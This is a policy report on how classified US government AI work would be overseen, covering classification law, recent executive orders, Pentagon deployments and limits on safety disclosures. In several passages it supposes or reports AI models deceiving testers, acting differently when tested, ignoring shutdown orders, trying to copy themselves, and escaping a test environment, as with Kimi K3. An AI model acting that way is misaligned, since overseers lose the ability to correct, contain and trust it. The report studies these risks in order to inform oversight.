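# Oversight and accountability of AI development conducted under classification

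## How government secrecy works and where it already covers AI

Oversight of classified AI development means checking the safety and conduct of AI work that a government keeps secret for national security. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time. Private companies build these models today, and people outside the companies do much of the checking. Independent researchers test the models once they are on sale, journalists report accidents, customers complain, and plaintiffs can ask a court to order the release of internal documents. If the United States government classified the work, nearly all of these people would no longer be able to see it.

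Under American practice, oversight of classified AI development would fall to a small group of people with security clearances: some members of Congress and their staff, inspectors general inside the agencies, government auditors, official testers, and the program's own safety staff. Earlier secret programs in nuclear weapons, intelligence and military technology provide a long record of how such people perform. Parts of the government's dealings with frontier AI development are already classified, though the development as a whole is not. Since June 2026, the classified parts have included the standard officials use to identify the models they most want to test.

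### Levels, clearances and compartments

President Obama's Executive Order 13526, of December 2009, sets the general rules for classification. Officials with the authority to classify put information at one of three levels, depending on the harm they expect from a leak: confidential for damage to national security, secret for serious damage, and top secret for exceptionally grave damage. The rules apply only to information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. Research that a company does with its own money and computers therefore stays outside the system until a contract or a statute brings it in.

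To read classified information, a person needs a clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The person must also have a "need to know", which means that whoever holds the information has judged that the person requires it for official work. This requirement restricts access much more than the clearance does. About four million people were eligible for access to classified information in 2017, but hardly any of them could have read the file on a given spy satellite. Similarly, a top secret clearance alone would not entitle an AI safety researcher to see the test results of a secret model that another group was building.

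Agencies can restrict access further by setting up a compartment, a group whose members may not discuss the information with anyone outside it, even people with clearances. Intelligence agencies do this routinely to protect their sources and methods. A special access program has stricter limits than its classification level normally requires. Only a few senior officials may create one, including the secretaries of defense and energy and the director of national intelligence. They must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules will not protect it. The Defense Department admits that some of its special access programs exist and conceals others. For a handful, called waived programs, it does not submit the normal written reports and informs only a few members of Congress.

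Compartments restrict what each person knows so that one spy or careless employee can give away less. This also harms safety, because an engineer who sees less of a system will notice fewer of its problems. Two teams may each have half of the evidence for a fault and not be allowed to ask each other about it.

Nuclear secrets have their own law, the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. The 1946 Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covers information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to generate energy, unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, regardless of who they are or who paid for the work. The Department of Energy administers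 the category and grants its own clearances.

That reach into private research interests people who want to restrict AI research. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent for classifying AI research, but also explains why a copy of the Act would run into trouble in court. The First Amendment protects academic research and probably commercial research too. A ban on publishing AI findings would then be a "classic prior restraint", a prohibition on speech before it occurs, which courts presume is unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government has to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. Mark and Scher think a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make it work, probably lack this protection while its algorithms probably have it, so the government would find it easier to restrict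 a finished model than the ideas behind it. The government can avoid the problem if a company accepts classification in a contract, or by building the model itself.

### Four tests of oversight

Four questions can test any arrangement for overseeing secret AI work.

- Who is told? Someone outside the program has to know that it exists, and has to learn of its failures early enough to act.
- Who can inspect? Listening to a briefing is a different thing from running tests on the model, reading its logs and questioning engineers without their managers in the room.
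- Who can order a stop? An overseer who finds a danger but has no power to halt training or use must persuade someone who has it.
- Who informs the public? Somebody has to be free to publish at least the outline of what the checks found, or voters cannot judge whether the checking works.

An oversight arrangement can pass one of these tests and fail the rest. For example, an auditor may have every document but no authority over the program, and a president who has that authority may never learn of a problem.

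### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Most of the order concerns the defense of computer networks. Section 3, which concerns frontier models, gave three officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up a review: the treasury secretary; the secretary of war, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code-breaking; and the homeland security secretary, acting through the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

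Under clause (a) they must develop "a classified benchmarking process" to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting several other officials. Developers and researchers receive the assessments "as appropriate", so nobody outside the government has a right to one. Because the clause measures only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone design a pathogen, or that resisted its operators' corrections, would not become a covered model for that reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the order within a wider shift of federal attention from AI safety, in the sense of alignment with human values, to AI security.

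Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework with three parts. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. They can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. Under the text, the 30 days run before release to "other trusted partners", which could come well before public release, although press accounts, such as one by Axios, describe the period as running before public release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

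Clause (c) rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The order does not stop a developer from declining to take part, or from releasing a model after a bad result. The Congressional Research Service lists three possible gaps: major developers may stay out, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

Of the four tests, section 3 does worst on stopping, because it gives nobody the power to halt a model. The administration has found that power elsewhere at least once. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required Anthropic, one of the leading developers, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. On who is told, the order requires no report to Congress, and it mentions neither Congress nor the inspectors general. Congress can still call hearings and demand documents,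 but it has to know what to ask for. The order assigns inspection to the NSA and its partners. As Axios noted, it gives no role by name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian body in the Commerce Department that had been testing models for safety.

### The framework that nobody outside may read

On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework had been "complete by the deadline" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), but the administration declined to publish it. Classification cannot be the reason, because the order makes only the benchmark and threshold secret. The same official conceded this, adding that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

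White House staff went over the document with invited companies on August 4. Attendees could not scan or photograph it, so even the firms that helped draft the rules now rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). CBS News reported on September 10 that the text was still unpublished.

Outsiders know the framework's contents mainly through people briefed on the meetings. Drawing on their account, Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that the document defines neither phrase clearly. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are not covered. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees may use it and detailed logs of who does.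 Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review together, which spreads the work but leaves no single office answerable for a mistake. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the test more realistic but leaves less time for changes. There is no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their models cause before release.

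These details may be right, but outsiders cannot check them against the document. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the rules covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that US allies were guessing too. A coalition of left and right called for publication, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that the secrecy benefited the large firms that had read the rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor (*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*) that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" in secret. Semafor also reported a concern that firms left out of the briefing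 might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

There is a fair argument for hiding the benchmark, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass or fail them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks worry the NSA. That argument is much harder to make for a document about procedures, and the White House did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons.

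### Models on classified networks

The use of frontier models has moved into secret settings faster than their development has. In the spring of 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) identifies the networks as Impact Level 6, which handles information up to the secret level, and Impact Level 7, which is for highly restricted data.

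James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told a conference on September 22 that frontier models would spread across the Defense Department's secret and top secret networks "and into [Special Access Programs] as well" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). The NSA and US Cyber Command, which share a commander, set up a joint task force to get commercial models onto their most sensitive systems faster, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. Once a model is used inside a special access program, its developers may be unable to learn how it behaves there.

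Anthropic's contract terms were an outside limit on secret uses of AI, and the Defense Department was able to remove that limit by changing suppliers. Anthropic's models were already in use in classified military systems when the company insisted on terms that would bar certain uses in mass surveillance of US citizens and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department wanted the software for "all lawful purposes", so it refused the terms and designated the company a supply chain risk. An official quoted in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other vendors by September 10. Two weeks later, an appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

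By then, President Trump had extended a related rule to agencies generally. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". Agencies must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system their missions depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The military reason is that a commander cannot depend on a tool that a supplier may switch off in wartime. However, the rule affects the third test, because a developer that discovers a dangerous fault in its model after delivery cannot withdraw it from a classified network without convincing the agency.

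The memorandum requires testing and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. These are checks inside the chain of command. Two White House officials review standard testing methods before publication, and the methods are published only "where appropriate". A classified annex was due within 90 days, by September 3.

After the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office and redesigned its website, experts urged it to share as much with the public as the old office had, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

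### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump named the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, head of a new task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Trump calls it the Super Intelligence Force because he prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune.

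The announcement does not make the group's work secret, and Trump said that the group would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. But the choice of leader matters because the director of national intelligence oversees the agencies that compartment information most heavily and is one of the few officials who can create a special access program. A civilian regulator leading the group would lack these powers and would probably be less inclined toward secrecy.

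### Arguments over a secret national project

None of this amounts to building frontier AI in secret, which some people want the government to do. They cite the risk of theft and rivalry with China. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at all mental work. The recommendation covered funding, contracts and priority for supplies. It didn't specify rules of secrecy, although the choice of the Manhattan Project as a model suggests them. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the leading companies guarded their weights and algorithms so poorly that China could steal them, that an American lead would then vanish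 at the worst moment, and that the government would end up bringing the work into secure facilities.

Mark and Scher describe a case in which secrecy seems to have worked. In 1940 physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would serve well in a nuclear reactor. German physicists made a similar measurement, got it wrong, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. But the episode also shows a risk of secrecy. The German error survived because nobody outside the German program could correct it, and engineers on a secret American AI project would likewise have no outsiders to correct their errors.

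Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, raised a similar objection in his 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He argues that if only a small group knows what the newest systems can do, few people could notice that the systems are not under control, and those few work for leaders who are in a race. The wider scientific community could not help because it would not know about the problem. He also objects that the handful of people in charge of such systems would hold an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the institutions that are supposed to restrain them, without anyone else knowing about it.

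*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, challenges the premise of the race by arguing that China is unlikely to sit still while the United States builds a decisive weapon, and will probably respond with sabotage or worse. A project large enough to matter would also be hard to hide because of the data centers it would need. Classification does not reliably stop spies either. Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union from inside Los Alamos when most of Congress did not know the laboratory existed. The Congressional Research Service sees a smaller version of the same danger in Executive Order 14409, because sensitive details about many companies' models become an attractive target once they are stored together in federal systems.

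The risk of theft is a strong reason to keep a model's weights secret, but a weak reason to hide from outside scientists that the model deceived its testers. A rival gains most from weights and training methods, while a safety reviewer mostly needs test results, incident records and an honest account of what the model can do. There is some overlap, since a detailed report of how a model broke into a network also teaches readers how to break into one. The government can also help prevent theft without classifying the research. NSPM-11 offers willing companies threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, and joint exercises in attacking their defenses.

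### How classification differs from company confidentiality

AI companies already keep many secrets. In March 2023, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, training data and computing power from its technical report on the model, citing competition and safety, and other developers have also disclosed little. Kokotajlo's objections apply as much to a company that trains a model in private for months as to a government. Before the 2026 order, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to new models for testing under agreements that, the Congressional Research Service points out, provided for no public transparency about the results.

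The two kinds of secrecy come apart when someone outside wants to break in.

| Test | Company confidentiality | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is told | Staff, investors, testers under contract, and regulators where a law requires it | People with a clearance and a need to know |
| Who can inspect | Testers whom the company invites, litigants with a court order, and anyone who buys the finished product | Cleared bodies that a statute or the agency admits |
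| Who can order a stop | Managers, the board, or a court | The agency head or the president; Congress by withholding money |
| Who informs the public | The company, and employees who risk a lawsuit | The agency that classified the information; others risk prison |

A legislature can also pass an ordinary public law that makes companies disclose information they would rather keep private. In 2025, California required large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but no state can impose such requirements on a classified federal program.

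In the 30-day review under Executive Order 14409, officials who examine a model must protect the developer's trade secrets, and developers who learn the classified threshold must keep it secret. If officials and the developer disagree about whether the model is safe, neither can make all the evidence public.

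## Deciding what to classify so that safety knowledge still reaches those who need it

Before a safety finding from a secret program can reach anyone outside, an official has to decide whether to classify it. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets four conditions for classifying information. The official must have the authority to classify it, the information must be the government's, and it must fall into one of eight subject categories. The official must also judge that a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to describe the damage. An official in significant doubt is supposed to leave the information unclassified.

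Nearly all military and intelligence work on AI fits at least one of the eight categories, which include weapons systems, intelligence methods, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems related to it. A test in which a military model ignored an order to shut down would fit at least two. Whether the result stays secret therefore depends mostly on how much harm one official expects from releasing it. The order does not require that official to weigh the harm from keeping it secret.

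### Who makes the decision

Only the president, the vice president and officials they have authorized can classify new information. In fiscal year 2024 there were 1,661 such officials at 19 agencies, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, inspects how agencies classify information. The authorized officials record their decisions in classification guides, which should tell everyone else which facts are secret, at what level and for how long. People with clearances can then classify "derivatively", which means marking a new document secret because it repeats or summarizes something already secret.

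Nearly all classification is derivative. In fiscal year 2017, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, more than 800 for each original, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. On a secret AI project, the engineer who writes up a failed safety test would therefore usually be the one who classifies it. If the guide lists all test results as secret, the engineer will mark them all secret, including those that would help only other safety teams.

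Classification guides are often poor. ISOO examined nine from the State Department, the Pentagon's advanced research agency and the Commerce Department (CAISI's parent), and found fault with eight. Two did not specify which classification level applied to each item. Three lacked specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the reader. At one agency with a sound guide, none of the employees inspectors interviewed knew it existed.

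An employee who is unsure whether to classify something has good reasons to choose secrecy. Someone who leaks classified information can go to prison, but *Security Classification of Information* explains that classifying too much breaks only an executive order and carries administrative penalties, such as a reprimand or the loss of a job. Secrecy also protects an office from outside criticism, while the people it harms may never learn what they were missing.

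### The rule against hiding mistakes

Section 1.7 of Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information, or keep it classified, in order to prevent embarrassment, restrain competition, delay the release of information that needs no protection, or conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error. It also forbids classifying basic scientific research unless the research is clearly related to national security.

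The words "in order to" make this rule a test of motive. An official who classifies an accident report because it reveals a weakness in a weapon has obeyed the rule, even if the report also embarrasses the agency. Almost any serious failure of a military AI model would reveal a weakness, so an official hiding a blunder could give the same reason as an honest one. In the nuclear weapons complex, officials went as far as concealing contamination from the plants' neighbors.

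There are several ways to enforce the rule. Someone with lawful access to the information may challenge its classification inside the agency, and the order promises protection from retribution. The challenger can then appeal to an interagency panel, most of whose members come from departments that classify heavily. ISOO can investigate complaints from anyone inside or outside the government and can require an agency to declassify information, although the agency may appeal to the president. Agency heads can discipline offenders and must remove classification authority from anyone who shows reckless disregard for the standards or a pattern of error.

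All of this happens inside the executive branch, and the order gives nobody a right to sue over a breach. In 2011, J. William Leonard, a former director of ISOO, filed a complaint arguing that the NSA had classified a harmless document that prosecutors then used in a leak case. He asked for sanctions against those responsible. ISOO, under a later director, found no violation.

Internal challenges to classification also work badly when information is compartmented. The person most likely to recognize that a secret is unnecessary may be a researcher at another laboratory who has seen the same fault, but who cannot challenge a document without knowing it exists. The Knight First Amendment Institute wants Congress to pay employees who win challenges and to fine the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify. These measures would give insiders a reason to object, but would not help researchers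 outside the compartment.

### Findings on overclassification since 1997

In 1994 Congress set up a bipartisan commission on government secrecy, led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its unanimous 1997 report described secrecy as an unusual form of regulation, because citizens cannot see the rules that restrict what they may know. The commission counted about three million people in government and industry who could classify information. It thought that excessive secrecy weakened the protection of real secrets, because people take classification less seriously when it is overused. It asked Congress to put the classification system into law and to allow classification only where there was a demonstrable need. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, lawmakers largely ignored this request, which the institute repeated nearly thirty years later.

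Nobody can currently measure how large the problem is. ISOO has published no government-wide count of classification decisions since 2017's, because the agencies' data were too inconsistent to use. Its director wrote in a letter on fiscal year 2018 that reforming data collection would be a "multi-year project". Cost figures are hardly more reliable. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in fiscal year 2021, $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and ISOO could not tell whether the spending had changed or only the accounting. Meanwhile, the Defense Department is introducing a new system to handle its growing volume of classified material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

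ISOO still inspects documents. In fiscal year 2024 it visited five agencies, read 161 classified documents and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent. The most common fault was a missing list of sources, so the figure mostly measures careless paperwork. A document can have all its paperwork in order and still be needlessly secret. The sample is also tiny compared with the tens of millions of classification decisions that agencies used to report each year. An AI program that joined this system could overclassify its safety findings for years without it showing up in any statistic.

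### How compartments create danger

The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report described what happens when the holders of a secret misjudge who needs it. In early 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, whom it had tracked to a meeting of al-Qaeda members, had a US visa, and that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The government did not put either man on a watchlist until August 2001, and both took part in the attacks a few weeks later. The commission objected that "need to know" assumes somebody can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It also found that agencies punished people for sharing too much but never for sharing too little, and it recommended a culture of "need to share".

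Sharing classified information more widely raises the risk of leaks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables from networks that agencies had opened to more users. But an AI program could share its safety findings widely while giving very few people access to the model's weights.

A case from the Manhattan Project is closer to AI safety, because the missing knowledge was technical. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium for the bomb that scientists were designing at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The army kept the two sites apart, and most of the workers at Oak Ridge did not know what they were making. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, told the story in a 1975 lecture. Senior people at Oak Ridge knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb required and assumed that they could safely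 store less than that. Nobody had told them that water slows neutrons down and that slow neutrons split uranium atoms far more readily. A bare sphere of highly enriched uranium metal needs about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, but less than one kilogram can be enough in water. The radiation could have killed everyone nearby, even without an explosion on the scale of a bomb.

Emilio Segrè, another Los Alamos physicist, noticed the danger on a visit when he saw workers moving uranium solution in large containers. Los Alamos calculated safe quantities and sent Feynman to deliver them. Feynman thought that people could not follow the safety rules reliably unless they understood the reasons, which the army's secrecy rule forbade him to give. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had told him to say, if the army refused, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for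 the plant's safety unless the staff there were fully informed. The officer in charge thought it over for a few minutes and agreed. Feynman explained how neutrons behave, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

Feynman was recalling this thirty years later and liked a good story, so the dialogue may not be exact, but the physics is not in doubt. The remedy required telling the engineers what could start a chain reaction, but not how to build the bomb. A technician who ran the servers for a secret AI model would be in much the same position as the Oak Ridge workers if nobody mentioned that the model had once tried to copy itself to another machine.

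Secrecy also slows later research, an effect the economist Daniel Gross measured in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019). During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on about 11,200 patent applications, many of them in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped examination of the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing abroad. The office lifted nearly all of the orders when the war ended. Gross compared the affected inventions with similar ones without orders, and found that secrecy held back the affected inventions' commercial use and reduced the number of later inventions that built on them. A later version of the study also found that firms moved their patenting out of the affected fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960.

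As far as Gross could tell, the orders did keep sensitive technology out of public view, so the government gained something from them. The patent office's reviewers presumably picked the more important inventions, which should have attracted more follow-up work than average, so the comparison may understate the loss. Gross studied invention rather than accidents, but safety research also builds on earlier results, and a secret technique for catching a deceptive model would probably attract fewer improvements too.

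Scholars who compare AI with nuclear technology disagree about whether secrecy helps. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that make the comparison. One found that the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret before the war had limited or ambiguous success. Another argued that secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside an organization. Soviet spies got secrets out of Los Alamos despite its security, and the philosopher Toby Ord concluded that leaks would also keep rivals close behind a secret AI project, so its leaders could not count on having time for safety research just before they finished.

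### Who would need the safety findings of a secret AI program

**Incident reports** describe accidents and near misses, such as a model that breaks out of its test environment. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes formal reports to a designated government body from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A classified program could file every formal report and contribute nothing to the wider exchange. Yet other laboratories may be running the same test software and other agencies may be using the same model, so they would need to know about the incident, as would the owner of any outside computer that the model reached.

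Open reporting can spread news of a safety incident quickly. In August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 escaped a testing environment and reached the open internet. A researcher published the finding, the press covered it, and by August 13 Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, had asked the commerce secretary about it in a public letter. If this happened in a special access program, most members of Congress would have no way to learn of it.

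**Test results** matter first to the people who decide whether to use a model, including commanders in other compartments who may be considering it. The developer needs them to fix faults, but under Executive Order 14409 it receives them only "as appropriate". If a test shows that a model can break into hospital software, hospitals have an interest too. Finding errors in the test itself requires scientists outside the testing team. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order lets the NSA director both set the classified threshold and decide which models cross it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake.

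Methods for making models safe are useful to everyone who trains a powerful model, including rivals. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model, the accident could harm Americans. For a similar reason, American officials told the Soviet Union in the 1960s about the idea of locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. An unauthorized Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States. More complicated safety technology is harder to share. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding which found that sharing it takes close technical cooperation and considerable trust, since each side risks exposing sensitive information. Some AI safety methods are also difficult to share because they make models more capable. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly for safety, but it also did much to make chatbots useful enough to sell.

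Signs of deceptive behavior include false answers from a model about its own actions and better behavior when it detects a test. One odd transcript looks like a glitch, and its meaning may become clear only when several laboratories see the same behavior in similarly trained models. Classifying the findings in separate compartments would prevent laboratories from making that comparison. Other developers using similar training methods most need these findings, along with evaluators whose tests assume that the model doesn't change its behavior when tested and any agency that relies on a related model for advice.

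### The reported halt to CAISI's publications

All four kinds of knowledge had begun to reach the public through company reports, independent researchers and government testers. In June 2026, White House officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, reportedly told one of those testers, CAISI, to pause its public reports on model reviews while the administration put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the Wall Street Journal story that reported the instruction. The Journal's anonymous sources linked it to fears that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing models and sharing results inside the government.

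Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role but argued that open findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's public reports on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published".

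The halt was only partial. CAISI (2026) published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 17 and released a joint evaluation of Kimi K3 with its British counterpart later that month. The agency's news list at NIST also shows work on GLM-5.3, guidance on preparing for incidents, and a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, therefore overstates the halt in reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research. By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff had reportedly been asked to answer informally to a White House office.

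All the model assessments on the list since June appear to concern Chinese models. That had been the pattern for some time, since the joint tests of American models on the list date from when the center was the AI Safety Institute. But the pause seems to have ruled out adding new ones. Americans can now read an official account of the weak safeguards in a Chinese model that few of them use, but not the government's current tests of the American models they use every day.

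The fear of helping attackers cannot explain everything that CAISI stopped publishing. Khanna complained that it had also stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which seem unlikely to help a hacker. The administration's own AI plan had asked for such evaluations.

### Releasing the finding and withholding the recipe

The officials who ordered the pause had a real concern, since a full account of a break-in also shows readers how to do it. One answer is to tell outsiders what happened in each case, but to tell only those who must repair the fault exactly how it happened.

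| Safety knowledge | Finding to release | Recipe to withhold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident report | What the model did, what harm followed, which safeguard failed | Working attack code, names of systems still at risk |
| Test result | What the model could do, how often, and how certain the testers are | Test questions, successful prompts, attack steps |
| Safety method | How the method works and how well it performed | Details that mainly make a model more capable |
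| Sign of deception | That the model deceived its testers, and what kind of training came before | Details of detectors that a later model could learn to evade |

The last row addresses a risk that arises because developers train models on public text. A detailed account of how testers caught one model lying could teach another model how to avoid being caught.

For decades, nuclear officials have released general facts while keeping technical details secret. Many entries in the Department of Energy's public list of declassified information begin with "the fact that". One entry covers the fact that a fission explosion sets off the fusion fuel in a hydrogen bomb, but the dimensions and materials remain secret. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 follows a similar pattern. It reported that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions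 than those of American models, but it did not include the prompts. Companies could use these findings when choosing a model. The findings could also lead a criminal to download GLM-5.2, but anyone can test an open model in an afternoon, and users can remove its safeguards.

Companies have disclosed part of what they found and withheld the rest. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened the controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This gave defenders a short warning before the weights were released. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld more that December, when they announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography without naming the algorithms or revealing their own methods.

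Publishing a finding while classifying the technical details fails when the finding is itself the valuable secret. In August 1945, other governments learned that an atomic bomb could be built. That month the US Army published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that covered the general physics but left out the bomb's design. An early printing mentioned that the by-products of fission could choke a reactor. The army cut the passage from the next edition, and Soviet translators who compared the two could see what the Americans thought worth hiding. A secret AI program that announced a new kind of capability would give rivals a similar hint about where to look. Such programs therefore have a reason to be vague about new capabilities, but that reason hardly applies to news that a model lied to its testers.

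The NSA's record with software flaws is also an argument against withholding the recipe for long. Guariglia (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told a House subcommittee in June that the NSA had kept flaws secret so that it could exploit them, and that criminals and foreign governments had then obtained the same exploits. The best-known case is EternalBlue, an NSA tool for breaking into Windows computers. He argued that as AI makes flaws easier to find, others will discover them sooner, and a secret flaw will be less useful to the agency that holds it. The argument is persuasive for software, because the maker cannot fix a flaw it does not know about. It is weaker for a biological recipe, because there may be no equivalent of a patch.

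Somebody therefore has to decide item by item what to classify, preferably in the classification guide and before the first incident puts pressure on anyone. An entry could state that the fact that a model deceived its evaluators is unclassified, but that the transcript is secret for a fixed period and goes to the developer within days. A security officer would know what an enemy could use but not what another laboratory needs, so a cleared safety researcher should help write the entries.

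## Informing Congress about a secret AI program

Members of Congress can receive classified information, including safety findings, because of the office they hold, without the background investigation that their staff must pass. But they rarely find out about a secret program unless an agency tells them, so Congress has passed laws that require agencies to report secret work to particular committees. The agency that runs an AI program, and the kind of secrecy it chooses, determine which committees would hear about it and how much they would learn.

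### The notification laws

The broadest duty comes from the National Security Act of 1947, as amended, which requires the president to keep the Senate and House intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. Agencies must also report significant failures, and the president must promptly report illegal activities. The committees have no right to approve an activity before it starts. The agencies' duty is subject to "due regard" for protecting exceptionally sensitive matters, and administrations have relied on those words to brief only a few members.

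Officials can meet a reporting requirement without telling the committees much. In early 1984 the CIA was mining harbors in Nicaragua, and its director, William Casey, mentioned this to the Senate Intelligence Committee in a single sentence of a long briefing. Barry Goldwater, the committee's chairman, who usually supported the CIA, said that nobody had properly informed him and sent Casey a furious letter. An agency could similarly use one line in a slide presentation to report that a model had deceived its testers.

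Stricter rules apply to covert actions, which are operations to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. The president must approve each one in writing and report it to both intelligence committees before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The president must give reasons for leaving out the other members, and do so again after 180 days if the restriction continues. Training a model would not be a covert action, but a CIA operation that used one to sabotage a foreign laboratory could be.

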